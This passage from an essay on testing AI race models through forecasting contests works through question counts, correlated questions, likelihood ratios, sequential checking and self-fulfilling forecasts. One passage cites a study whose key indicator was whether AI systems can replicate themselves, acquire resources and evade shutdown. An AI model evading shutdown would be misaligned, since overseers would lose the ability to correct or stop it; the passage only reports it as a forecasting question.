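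The remaining 19 percent is almost entirely the risk of getting no clear answer. The chance that 31 questions produce a ratio of 20 to 1 for the wrong model is only about 0.3 percent. Serafini and colleagues argue that evaluators should be allowed to express no preference, since readers then learn that the forecasts performed similarly or that there were too few data. In their example with 10,000 map cells, one forecast implies about 10 cells with earthquakes and the other about 3. An evaluator should prefer the first if more than 12 cells have earthquakes, the second if fewer than 2 do, and neither if the number is from 2 to 12.

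Telling models apart by their forecasts of rare events takes many questions. If one model gives a treaty a 5 percent chance, another gives it 2 percent, and the 5 percent figure is correct, it takes 184 independent questions of this kind, on average, to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 in favor of the first model.

### Questions that share a cause

These counts assume that the questions are independent, but questions about an AI race often aren't. In September 2026, six AI companies signed the same White House accord, as Mascellino reported. Suppose organisers had asked beforehand whether each company would sign, and one model had given 70 percent and the other 40 percent every time. Multiplying the six factors of 1.75 gives a ratio of 29 to 1, which passes the standard. But the six signatures were one event, so the ratio should be only about 1.75 to 1.

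The usual correction is to divide the number of questions by

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of questions in a group and *r* is the correlation between the score differences of two questions in the same group. The result is the effective number of questions, meaning the number of independent questions that would carry the same evidence. For the accord, *m* is 6 and *r* is close to 1, so the six questions count as one.

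Most groups are less extreme. If five developers face the same pressures in the same half-year, the correlation might be 0.3. That makes the divisor 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2, and raises the number of questions needed from 31 to 31 × 2.2, or about 69. The same correction applies to results. If an analyst treats such questions as independent and finds a ratio of 20 to 1, dividing its logarithm by 2.2 reduces the ratio to roughly 4 to 1.

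Nobody appears to have measured this correlation for questions about AI developers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of grouping in tests of language models, where several questions often concern the same passage of text. The table shows how much the standard error grew when Miller accounted for the groups. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes all groups in a test are the same size.

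| Test | Questions | Groups | Increase in standard error | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | 0.5 |
| MGSM (the same maths problems in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | 0.3 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | 0.1 |

An exam is a rough guide to corporate behaviour, but the range is useful for planning. With questions in groups of five, a correlation of 0.1 within each group would raise the number of questions needed from 31 to 44, and a correlation of 0.5 would raise it to 93.

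Adding more questions to a group helps little. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, five questions count as 2.3 independent ones and ten count as 2.7. No number of them counts as more than 1/0.3, or 3.3. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies the same formula to repeated answers from an AI system and calls this limit the "correlation ceiling". Organisers adding ten questions should therefore look for new subjects instead of asking about the same event at five more companies.

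Questions can also share a cause that isn't apparent when they are written. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster answering questions in September 2024 about American politics in 2025, such as whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depended on the presidential election. A forecaster who treated one result as certain would do extremely well if that candidate won and badly otherwise. This strategy gives a better chance of finishing first than honest forecasts would. The winner of one forecasting contest for 2022 admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning.

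In a race contest, the hidden event could be a serious AI accident or the collapse of the US-China trade truce. Either could change the answers to dozens of questions in different groups, and the correction above would not account for this. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasts for each. If modellers registered their forecasts for 2027 and 2028 together in December 2026, an accident in early 2027 could affect both years' results.

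Modellers could be more exact by registering joint probabilities. A simulated race model already contains them, because each draw includes every developer's actions. The modeller could register, for example, a 50 percent chance that all six companies sign, a 30 percent chance that none do and a 20 percent chance that only some do. The likelihood ratio then uses the probability of the whole pattern, so nobody has to guess a correlation afterwards.

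### Averaging over a broad family

Models in the same family can disagree, and averaging their forecasts makes the family harder to test. In the worked example about developer A, one theory with the same parameter ranges gave forecasts of 10, 14.5, 23.5 and 23.5 percent, depending on the linking assumption and on what developers knew. The base rate was 20 percent. The table shows how many independent questions of this kind it would take, on average, for the results to favor the forecast over the base rate by 20 to 1 if the forecast were right.

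| Forecast | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 82 |
| 14.5 percent | 293 |
| 23.5 percent | 815 |
| 17.9 percent (average of the four versions) | about 2,000 |

Telling the average apart from the base rate takes the most questions because some versions are above the base rate and others are below it, so their differences mostly cancel. Even the most distinctive version would take 82 questions.

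Averaging also increases the number of questions needed when some of a family's members make bold forecasts. Suppose half the members give an event 70 percent and the other half give it the base rate of 40 percent, so the family's average is 55 percent. If events happen 55 percent of the time, the average forecast needs 66 questions on average to beat the base rate by 20 to 1, and about 129 to have a four-in-five chance of doing so. If the bolder members are right and events happen 70 percent of the time, the family needs 22 questions on average, compared with 16 for those members alone.

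The organisers can reduce the penalty for averaging across a family by calculating the probability each member gave to the entire set of outcomes, and then averaging those probabilities, instead of averaging the forecasts for each question. With ten members of equal weight, the result can't be lower than a tenth of the best member's probability. Averaging therefore lowers the family's total log score by at most ln(10), or 2.3, relative to its best member. At 0.184 per question, making up that difference adds about 13 questions to the original 16. In effect, this method gradually gives more weight to the members that have forecast well, according to a rule set in advance. It works only if each member keeps the same assumptions across all the questions. If a modeller could pick a different linking assumption for each question, the family would in effect have far more than ten members, and the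 maximum penalty would be larger.

### Why ranking forecasters takes longer

People who compare human forecasters usually quote larger numbers. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* describes a simulation of 1,000 contests between a perfect forecaster, who always stated the true probability, and less accurate rivals. The true probabilities ranged evenly from 0 to 1. The rivals' forecasts came from adding random noise of different sizes to the true log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A paired t-test checked whether the difference in average log score was statistically significant.

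With 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was significant less than half the time. The least accurate forecaster had an average log score of 0.581, compared with 0.501 for the perfect forecaster, but beat it in about 8 percent of contests with 50 questions. A forecaster with half as much noise, whose forecasts were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, beat it about 24 percent of the time. All the questions were independent, so forecasters would be harder to tell apart in real contests.

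A reader reached similar figures with simpler arithmetic. If every event has a 45 percent chance, a forecaster who always states 55 percent will look better than an accurate one 24 percent of the time after 51 questions, and 8 percent of the time after 201. Another commenter wondered whether a difference that 100 questions can't reveal matters. The author replied that a forecaster who is consistently off by 10 points is noticeably worse, which seems right, because a government might well act differently on a 55 percent chance of a broken commitment than on a 45 percent chance.

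Two race models can be easier to separate than two forecasters, partly because their forecasts may be much further apart and partly because the statistical question is easier. In the example with forecasts of 70 and 40 percent, the two score equally well on average if the event happens 55 percent of the time. An analyst using a t-test has to show that the real frequency is above 55 percent, and needs about 77 questions for a four-in-five chance of doing so at the usual 5 percent level. An analyst who compares likelihoods only has to decide between 70 and 40 percent, and needs about 31 questions.

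In either case, the analyst should compare the models question by question, which a likelihood ratio does automatically. Miller points out that subtracting one overall average from another wastes information, because some questions are hard for every model. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, as in one of Miller's examples, pairing the scores halves the variance of the difference.

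### When both models are wrong

The saving from 77 questions to 31 depends on assuming that one of the two models is right, and a likelihood ratio can't check this assumption. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, imagine that a fair coin decides whether it rains each day, while one forecaster always gives rain a 60 percent chance and the other always gives it 10 percent. Both are wrong, but a good comparison should favour the first, and the likelihood ratio does. By the same arithmetic as before, it reaches 20 to 1 for the first forecaster after about six days on average, even though that forecaster's probability is 10 points too high.

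Kavaler and Smorodinsky nevertheless give a strong reason to use the likelihood ratio. They prove that a test based on it is essentially the only one that meets three conditions for a fair comparison. First, the comparison must not depend on who made which forecast. Second, neither forecaster should expect, by their own probabilities, that it will strongly favour the other. Third, if one forecaster gave some set of outcomes a relatively higher probability, that forecaster must have a chance of coming out ahead when those outcomes occur.

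The worst case is a true frequency near the break-even point. If the models give 70 and 40 percent and the event really happens 55 percent of the time, both are off by 15 points. Yet after 31 questions, there is a 37 percent chance that one of them, which could be either, leads by at least 20 to 1. Two simple safeguards are to compare each race model with the base rate as well and to check the frequencies directly. If a model gave 70 percent on 31 questions and 17 of the events happened, its forecasts look too high, regardless of the other model's score.

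### Checking after every resolution

People will check which model is ahead many times during a contest that runs for years. Repeated checking undermines ordinary significance tests, but it is much less of a problem for a likelihood ratio between two fixed models.

Suppose the 40 percent model is right. After one question, the ratio in favour of the 70 percent model will on average be

0.4 × 1.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.

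The ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 euro and makes only fair bets. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 euros is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. Organisers can check the ratio after every resolution and stop as soon as it reaches 20 to 1, and the wrong model will win this way at most 5 percent of the time. If the 70 percent model is right, such a contest ends after 16 to 19 questions on average. This is slightly higher than the earlier figure because the last question usually takes the ratio a little past 20.

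*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) extends this idea to cases where neither forecaster has to be right. Its method produces a range for the average difference in scores after each outcome. With 95 percent probability, every one of these ranges contains the true average difference up to that outcome, so an analyst can stop as soon as a range excludes zero. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval has this guarantee only for one sample size chosen in advance. The new ranges are wider because they have to hold after every outcome.

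One test of the method used 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, with probabilities from betting odds and from the website FiveThirtyEight. The betting odds were more accurate, but by only 0.0006 to 0.0027 on the Brier score, and it took roughly 10,000 games to show a clear lead. A second test compared ways of correcting rain forecasts. At Brussels, one was significantly better than another in 2012, lost its clear lead later that year and did not regain it until 2016. An early winner among race models could lose its lead in the same way if developers or governments changed how they behave.

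Organisers should limit how often they check the result of a race contest, for two reasons. Early checks favour models that gave high probabilities, because only yes answers can come in before a question's deadline. The forecasts would also cover months at a time, while the standard method of Choe and Ramdas assumes that each outcome is known before the next forecast. They offer more cautious versions for forecasts made further ahead and call finding a more powerful one a challenging problem. A workable compromise is to register new forecasts every half-year and check the result only when every question from that half-year has resolved or been annulled.

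### How many useful questions resolve in a year

General forecasting contests have plenty of questions. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses 113 yes-or-no questions from one quarter of a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters, a rate of about 450 a year. A contest about AI developers has a much narrower subject. The table below estimates how many questions it would have each year if it followed five developers.

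| Subject | How the questions arise | Questions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Five developers, two half-years, two kinds of commitment | 20 |
| Model releases | Five developers, four quarters | 20 |
| Published outside assessments | Five developers, once a year | 5 |
| Joint safety announcements | One question each quarter | 4 |
| Chinese responses to export controls | About two new American measures | 2 |
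| Total | | 51 |

If judges annul 8 percent of these, the rate on Metaculus, about 47 remain. Many of them won't separate the models, because both will forecast roughly the base rate. If the models differ by at least 30 points on half of the 47, that leaves about 24 useful questions a year. Half is a guess, and probably a generous one given how close the forecasts in the worked example were.

The next table combines this estimate with the earlier calculations. The first forecast in each row belongs to the model that is right. The columns for years use the figures for questions in groups of five with a correlation of 0.3.

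| Forecasts | Questions on average | For a four-in-five chance | The same, in groups | Years at 12 a year | Years at 24 a year | Years at 48 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 20 percent | 3 | 5 | 11 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 80 and 30 percent | 6 | 10 | 22 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 70 and 40 percent | 16 | 31 | 69 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 60 and 40 percent | 37 | 72 | 159 | 13 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 55 and 45 percent | 150 | 293 | 645 | 54 | 27 | 13 |

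A contest that started in January 2027 would probably be decided by the end of 2029 if the differences were 30 points, but it would last into the 2050s if they were 10 points. Following more developers would add questions but little evidence, because most of the new questions would join existing groups.

### Choosing questions by disagreement

Organisers can shorten the contest by choosing questions on which the models disagree. Suppose that the 47 questions in a year consist of 8 with forecasts of 80 and 30 percent, 16 with 70 and 40, and 23 with 55 and 45. If the first model is right, the expected gains are:

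- 8 questions at 0.534 each: 4.3
- 16 questions at 0.184 each: 2.9
- 23 questions at 0.020 each: 0.5

The 8 questions with the largest gap supply more than half of the evidence, and the 23 with the smallest supply 6 percent. Replacing those 23 with 8 more questions like the first group would therefore give more evidence from fewer questions. In a related result, Kavaler and Smorodinsky show that if the analyst disregards rounds in which two forecasters say nearly the same thing, the likelihood ratio will very probably identify the better one within a fixed number of rounds.

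To choose questions this way, the organisers could draft perhaps 200 and run every model on all of them. They would calculate the expected gain for each question twice, assuming first that one model is right and then the other, and keep the questions with the highest averages. Modellers should not be able to change their forecasts after they learn which questions were selected.

Conditional questions are a good place to look for disagreement between models. In the worked example, the race model gave a 14.5 percent chance overall that developer A weakens its framework, but 25 percent if a fifth developer joined. A rival model in which the number of developers doesn't matter would give 10 percent in both cases. If the race model is right, telling the two apart takes about 300 questions on average with overall forecasts, but only about 32 with conditional forecasts whose conditions are met.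 If each condition has a 30 percent chance, the organisers would need to register about 108 conditional questions. The conditions must be separate events, because 108 questions that all depend on the same fifth developer would mostly resolve or lapse together.

Shorter periods can also help. Suppose two models give a developer a 70 and a 40 percent chance of weakening some commitment within a year. If the risk is constant, this is about 26 and 12 percent per quarter. Four quarterly questions yield 0.29 in total, compared with 0.184 for the single yearly one, because the organisers learn how often the developer weakens a commitment, not just whether it did so at least once. The advantage is smaller if one weakening makes another in the next quarter more or less likely.

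Choosing questions on which models disagree also selects for mistakes. A model may give 90 percent on a question because its theory differs from the others, or because a parameter range or linking assumption is badly wrong. Suppose two models give 90 and 20 percent and the true chance is 60 percent. The average gain is then 0.07, compared with 1.15 if the true chance were 90 percent, and reaching 20 to 1 takes 42 questions instead of 3. Organisers should therefore plan for more questions than the formula suggests. They could also add ten questions picked at random from the draft list and score them separately, as a rough check on whether the winner also forecasts ordinary events well.

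## What a good or bad score says about a race model

Suppose a preemption model beats a restraint model by 20 to 1 after three years of questions about safety frameworks, model releases and trade measures. A reader then has good reason to prefer its forecasts of such events. But most people who use race models want to know other things, such as whether developers would hold back just before building AGI, and there are several reasons to doubt that they can learn this from the score.

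### Early events and the end of a race

A developer that weakens its safety policy risks some bad press, but one that believes it is weeks away from AGI might think its survival is at stake and behave quite differently. The best evidence on how much near-term events reveal about distant outcomes is in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. In April and May 2023, they ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

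The 22 participants spent eight weeks considering the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. Half were domain experts concerned about the risk, and half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent. Participants also looked for events that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds.

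The best shared indicator was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The table shows how the answer would change the estimates of the median pair, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
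| Evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| They don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15 percent chance and Yael gave it 31.5 percent, which the researchers combined into 22 percent. They calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap by about 5 percent on average, from 22.7 to 21.5 points. They got this percentage from their "value of discrimination", which measures disagreement by how much each person would improve their log score by adopting the other's forecast if the other is right. Weighting the gaps in the table directly gives a slightly smaller reduction, to 21.7 points. All of the expected convergence comes from the case where evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes less worried.

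A second measure, the "value of information", applies to one person. In the researchers' example, Alice thinks that catastrophe has a 20 percent chance. She also sees a 35 percent chance that AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate of catastrophe would be 28 percent if that happened and 15.7 percent if it didn't. Using natural logarithms, her expected log score on the catastrophe question is:

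- 0.500 with no further information
- 0.490 once she knows whether AI showed this behaviour
- 0 once she knows whether the catastrophe happens

The question is therefore worth 0.010 out of a possible 0.500, or 2 percent, about as much as some of the concerned group's best questions. When the researchers picked the best question for each participant, the median value was 5 percent of the maximum for the concerned group and 10 percent for the sceptics.

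Questions about what governments do matter a great deal for race models, but most scored poorly. A US law requiring tests before deployment was worth nothing to the median person in either group. An armed conflict between China and Taiwan was worth 0.04 percent of the maximum to the concerned group and nothing to the sceptics. An enforced international pause of at least six months would have mattered more to the concerned group, whose median member would put the risk at 9 percent after a pause and about 22 percent without one. But that group gave a pause only a 5 percent chance, so the question was worth just 0.27 percent. The exception, a declared war of at least a year between major powers, was worth 2 percent to the concerned group, the second-highest figure for any question resolving by 2030, but almost nothing to the sceptics.

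One of the study's indicators has apparently come true already. Participants estimated the chance that AI would be responsible for solving a famous open mathematical problem by 2030, and the medians were 10 percent in the concerned group and 20 percent among the sceptics. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the problems on the study's list (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Under the study's rules, a panel would still have to agree that AI identified the key pieces. A surprising event can still be weak evidence about the outcome people care about. The median concerned participant had expected to put the risk at 20 percent after such a result and at about 24 percent without one, and the sceptics expected almost no change.

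Accuracy on early questions may not show whose long-term views to trust either. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, people's accuracy on the resolved questions barely correlated with their estimates of long-term risks. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

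The two groups did differ on AI. The table gives the probability each assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU benchmark | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY benchmark | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

These questions all depended on how fast language models improved. If they count as a single event, the results favour the experts by only about 3 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were independent. Even the larger ratio would be evidence about the speed of progress, not about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

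These results are a good reason for caution, but a race contest can still be useful. The 5 percent figure is for one indicator, and the researchers didn't ask how participants would respond to several results together. Most of the forecasts were also ten-minute estimates. More importantly, a person's views on Olympiad medals and on extinction can come from unrelated reasoning, whereas a race model derives its early and late predictions from the same assumptions about incentives. If developers don't respond to rivals as the model assumes while the stakes are modest, its account of the final stage needs other support.

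How much a win matters therefore depends on whether the same incentives will still apply in the final stage. Suppose a reader considers the two models equally plausible, and puts the risk that a race ends in disaster at 30 percent if the preemption model is right and 10 percent if the restraint model is. The overall risk is then 20 percent. A 20 to 1 win for the preemption model raises it to 29 percent. But if the reader gives only a one in four chance that behaviour in the contest carries over to the final stage, and otherwise learns nothing from the contest, the risk rises only to about 22 percent.

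### When the linking assumption gets the blame

A modeller whose forecasts fail can say that the theory was right and the linking assumption was wrong. The physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem in 1906. Scientists never test a hypothesis alone, because they need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions is false, but the experiment doesn't show which.

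Sometimes it is right to keep the theory. When Uranus strayed from the orbit calculated from Newton's laws, some astronomers proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Astronomers later tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet they called Vulcan, but no such planet existed and Newton's theory was at fault. In both cases, the new assumption led to a prediction that observers could check. A race modeller who blames the link should likewise have to propose a different link and make new forecasts with it.

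Registering rival links from the start is better. In this invented example, models A and B each forecast 20 independent questions about whether developers will weaken their safety frameworks, using both the absolute and the proportional link from the worked example. Nine of the events happen. The brackets show how probable these outcomes were under each combination of model and link, scaled so that the best gets 100.

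| | Absolute link | Proportional link |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% on each question (4) | 45% on each question (100) |
| Model B | 25% on each question (15) | 30% on each question (37) |

If the organisers had registered only the absolute link, the outcomes would have favoured model B by nearly 4 to 1, and A's author would have blamed the link for the result. With only the proportional link, the outcomes would have favoured A by 2.7 to 1. With both links registered and all four combinations equally plausible at the start, adding up the rows and columns puts model A ahead by 104 to 52, or 2 to 1, and the proportional link ahead by about 7 to 1. The outcomes are much better evidence about how a loss of safety shows up in published policies than about which race model is right.

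A modeller who thinks of a third link after the results are in can enter it only as a new forecast on questions that have not yet resolved. Other evidence can also test a link directly. For example, evaluators with access similar to employees' could check whether companies that cut back on internal testing later weaken their published commitments.

Participants in the adversarial collaboration limited excuses in another way, by stating in advance how each answer would change their estimates. Their statements also showed that some answers would increase disagreement. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own risk estimates by 2030. Riley, a concerned participant, would go from 30 percent to 15 if they did and to about 34 if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay near zero in either case. Both expected the answer to be no, which would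 widen the gap between their estimates.

Race modellers could register how much losing the contest would reduce their confidence in the theory. If a modeller answers "not at all", readers will know that the modeller doesn't regard the contest as a test of the theory.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to any forecast with enough authority and reach. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls this influence of predictions on what they predict "performativity". A forecast of light traffic can turn out wrong because it attracts drivers. A video that is predicted to be popular on a website may get more clicks because the site displays it prominently.

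Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied to Morgenstern in 1954. They showed that a public forecast can still be correct if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. Suppose that developer A would weaken its safety framework with a probability of 50 percent if nobody published a forecast, and that each extra ten points of published probability embarrasses the company enough to lower the chance by four points. If *p* is the published forecast, the chance becomes

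0.5 − 0.4*p*.

A forecast of 50 percent is wrong because it lowers the chance to 30 percent. The forecast would be right at about 36 percent, because the chance would then also be 36 percent.

If the company's response doesn't change smoothly with the published forecast, there may be no correct forecast. For example, if the company has a 60 percent chance of weakening its framework when the published forecast is 40 percent or lower, and a 20 percent chance when it is higher, any published forecast will be wrong. This could easily happen if executives pay attention to a forecast only when it makes the news.

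Self-fulfilling forecasts are a worse problem for a test of race models, because they can earn a good score without the theory being right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish "learning", where a forecaster scores well by predicting existing conditions, from "steering", where the forecaster moves conditions towards an easier outcome. Suppose that a forecast of *p* makes rivals expect a weaker policy and raises the chance to 0.2 + 0.6*p*. The expected Brier score is then

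0.2 + 0.2*p*(1 − *p*).

A forecast of 50 percent is the only one that matches the chance it produces, and it has the worst expected score, 0.25. Forecasts of 0 and 100 percent have the best, 0.20. The Brier score is no longer proper, because a forecaster can score better by making the outcome more certain than by stating an accurate probability.

Checking whether events happen as often as forecast wouldn't reveal the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that one can always find forecasts that pass demanding calibration tests even when the forecasts influence outcomes, but warns that such forecasts aren't always desirable. In the example, a model that always forecast 50 percent would be perfectly calibrated, although only 20 percent of the events would have happened if it had forecast zero.

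The distortion is small when the forecast has little influence on the outcome. If a forecast of p makes the chance of the event 0.2 + 0.1*p, the forecast with the best expected score is about 19 percent, and the forecast that equals the resulting chance is about 22 percent. Few executives are likely to change a policy because of a table in an obscure contest. The problem would grow if the contest became well known, particularly if governments or journalists relied on it.

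Outside AI policy, some predictions do affect the outcomes they predict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites mathematical models of stock prices, which influence what traders do, and the property website Zillow, whose estimates directly affect sale prices. Nobody appears to have documented a published forecast that changed what an AI developer or a state did in a race.

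Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and some safety organisations use a supposed race with China to justify lower safety standards for military AI, and they call the result a "self-fulfilling prophecy". They compare current practice with the risk limits that American engineers developed for nuclear power during the Cold War, which show that rivalry doesn't have to lead to looser standards. But they don't measure how much race talk changed any particular decision, and the companies might have wanted looser standards anyway. Their argument is about talk of an arms race in general rather than about models, but if they are right, a prominent model that portrays racing as inevitable could help cause the behaviour it predicts.

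Developers can also deliberately change how a question resolves. A company that dislikes a forecast about the first half of 2027 can postpone its new policy from June 30 to July 1. Companies usually have larger concerns than their score in a forecasting contest, but shifting a date by a day is easy. Organisers can make such delays less useful by asking the same question about consecutive periods, so that a short delay moves the event into the next question. They can also include events that require several independent decisions.

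Sealing the forecasts until the outcomes are known prevents most of this, but makes them useless to policymakers in the meantime. As a compromise, the organisers could publish the forecasts for a random half of the questions and seal the rest. If events happened more often in the published half, publication may have encouraged them. With 30 questions in each half and events that happen about half the time, this method could detect only a strong influence, because the difference would have to be around 25 percentage points to be statistically significant.

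### Models built for insight

Some modellers say, reasonably, that they are trying to clarify incentives and never meant to forecast anything. *Why Model?*, a 2008 essay by Joshua Epstein, who builds simulations of societies, lists sixteen reasons for modelling other than prediction. For example, Thomas Schelling modelled segregation by moving two kinds of counters around a board, and showed that neighbourhoods can become sharply divided even if everyone would be content in a mixed one. The model shows that sharp segregation isn't proof of strong prejudice, though it doesn't forecast what will happen in any particular city.

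Race models can be useful in the same way. The prisoner's dilemma shows that two developers who would both prefer to work safely can still end up racing. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can restrain each other without a treaty if they can see and respond to each other's progress. Both are claims about what is possible, so a poor forecasting score wouldn't refute them. For these models, Green goes too far in suggesting that game theory's other uses are ill founded if it can't forecast.

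But modellers often go further. When Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more hostile teams take fewer precautions, they imply a forecast about the direction of change. Gan's conclusion that the White House accord doesn't slow the race is a forecast about six named companies, even without a probability attached. A policy recommendation implies a forecast too. There is little reason to adopt the windfall pledge of Bova and colleagues unless signing it makes firms more careful.

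A modeller could fairly answer that, mathematically, such claims hold only if everything else stays the same, but governments adopt policies while other things are changing. If those changes are usually large enough to hide a policy's effect from a forecaster, they may also make the policy not worth adopting. The modeller should then present the result as a possibility, without recommending the policy.

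Other people can still register forecasts based on a model whose author disclaims them. A bad score would then count mainly against the parameter ranges and linking assumptions those people chose, unless the author had endorsed these beforehand. It would help to ask each author, before the contest, which of the paper's conclusions they would stand by as forecasts.

### What each result would justify

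Every race model would quite likely lose to the base rate. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts did better, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. A race model could lose for the same reason in a quiet year and still be useful in a crisis, so a loss is stronger evidence against a model if the contest covered a period in which developers or governments changed course.

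| Result | What a reader can infer | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| One family beats its rivals and the base rate under every registered link | Its account of how developers and states behave in ordinary competition deserves more trust | The final stage of a race may involve different incentives, and publication may have affected the outcomes |
| One family wins, but only under one link | The combination of theory and link forecasts well | The evidence may support the link more than the theory |
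| One family beats its rivals but not the base rate | It is the most accurate of the race models, but adds nothing useful to short-term forecasts | All the models may be wrong |
| All families lose to the base rate | Policymakers shouldn't use these versions of the models for short-term forecasts | The core mechanisms may still be right if the links or parameters were poor, or if little happened during the contest |
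| No clear difference between families | Readers have little reason to change their minds about which family is right | The forecasts may have been too similar or the questions too few; if neither is true, both families may be wrong |
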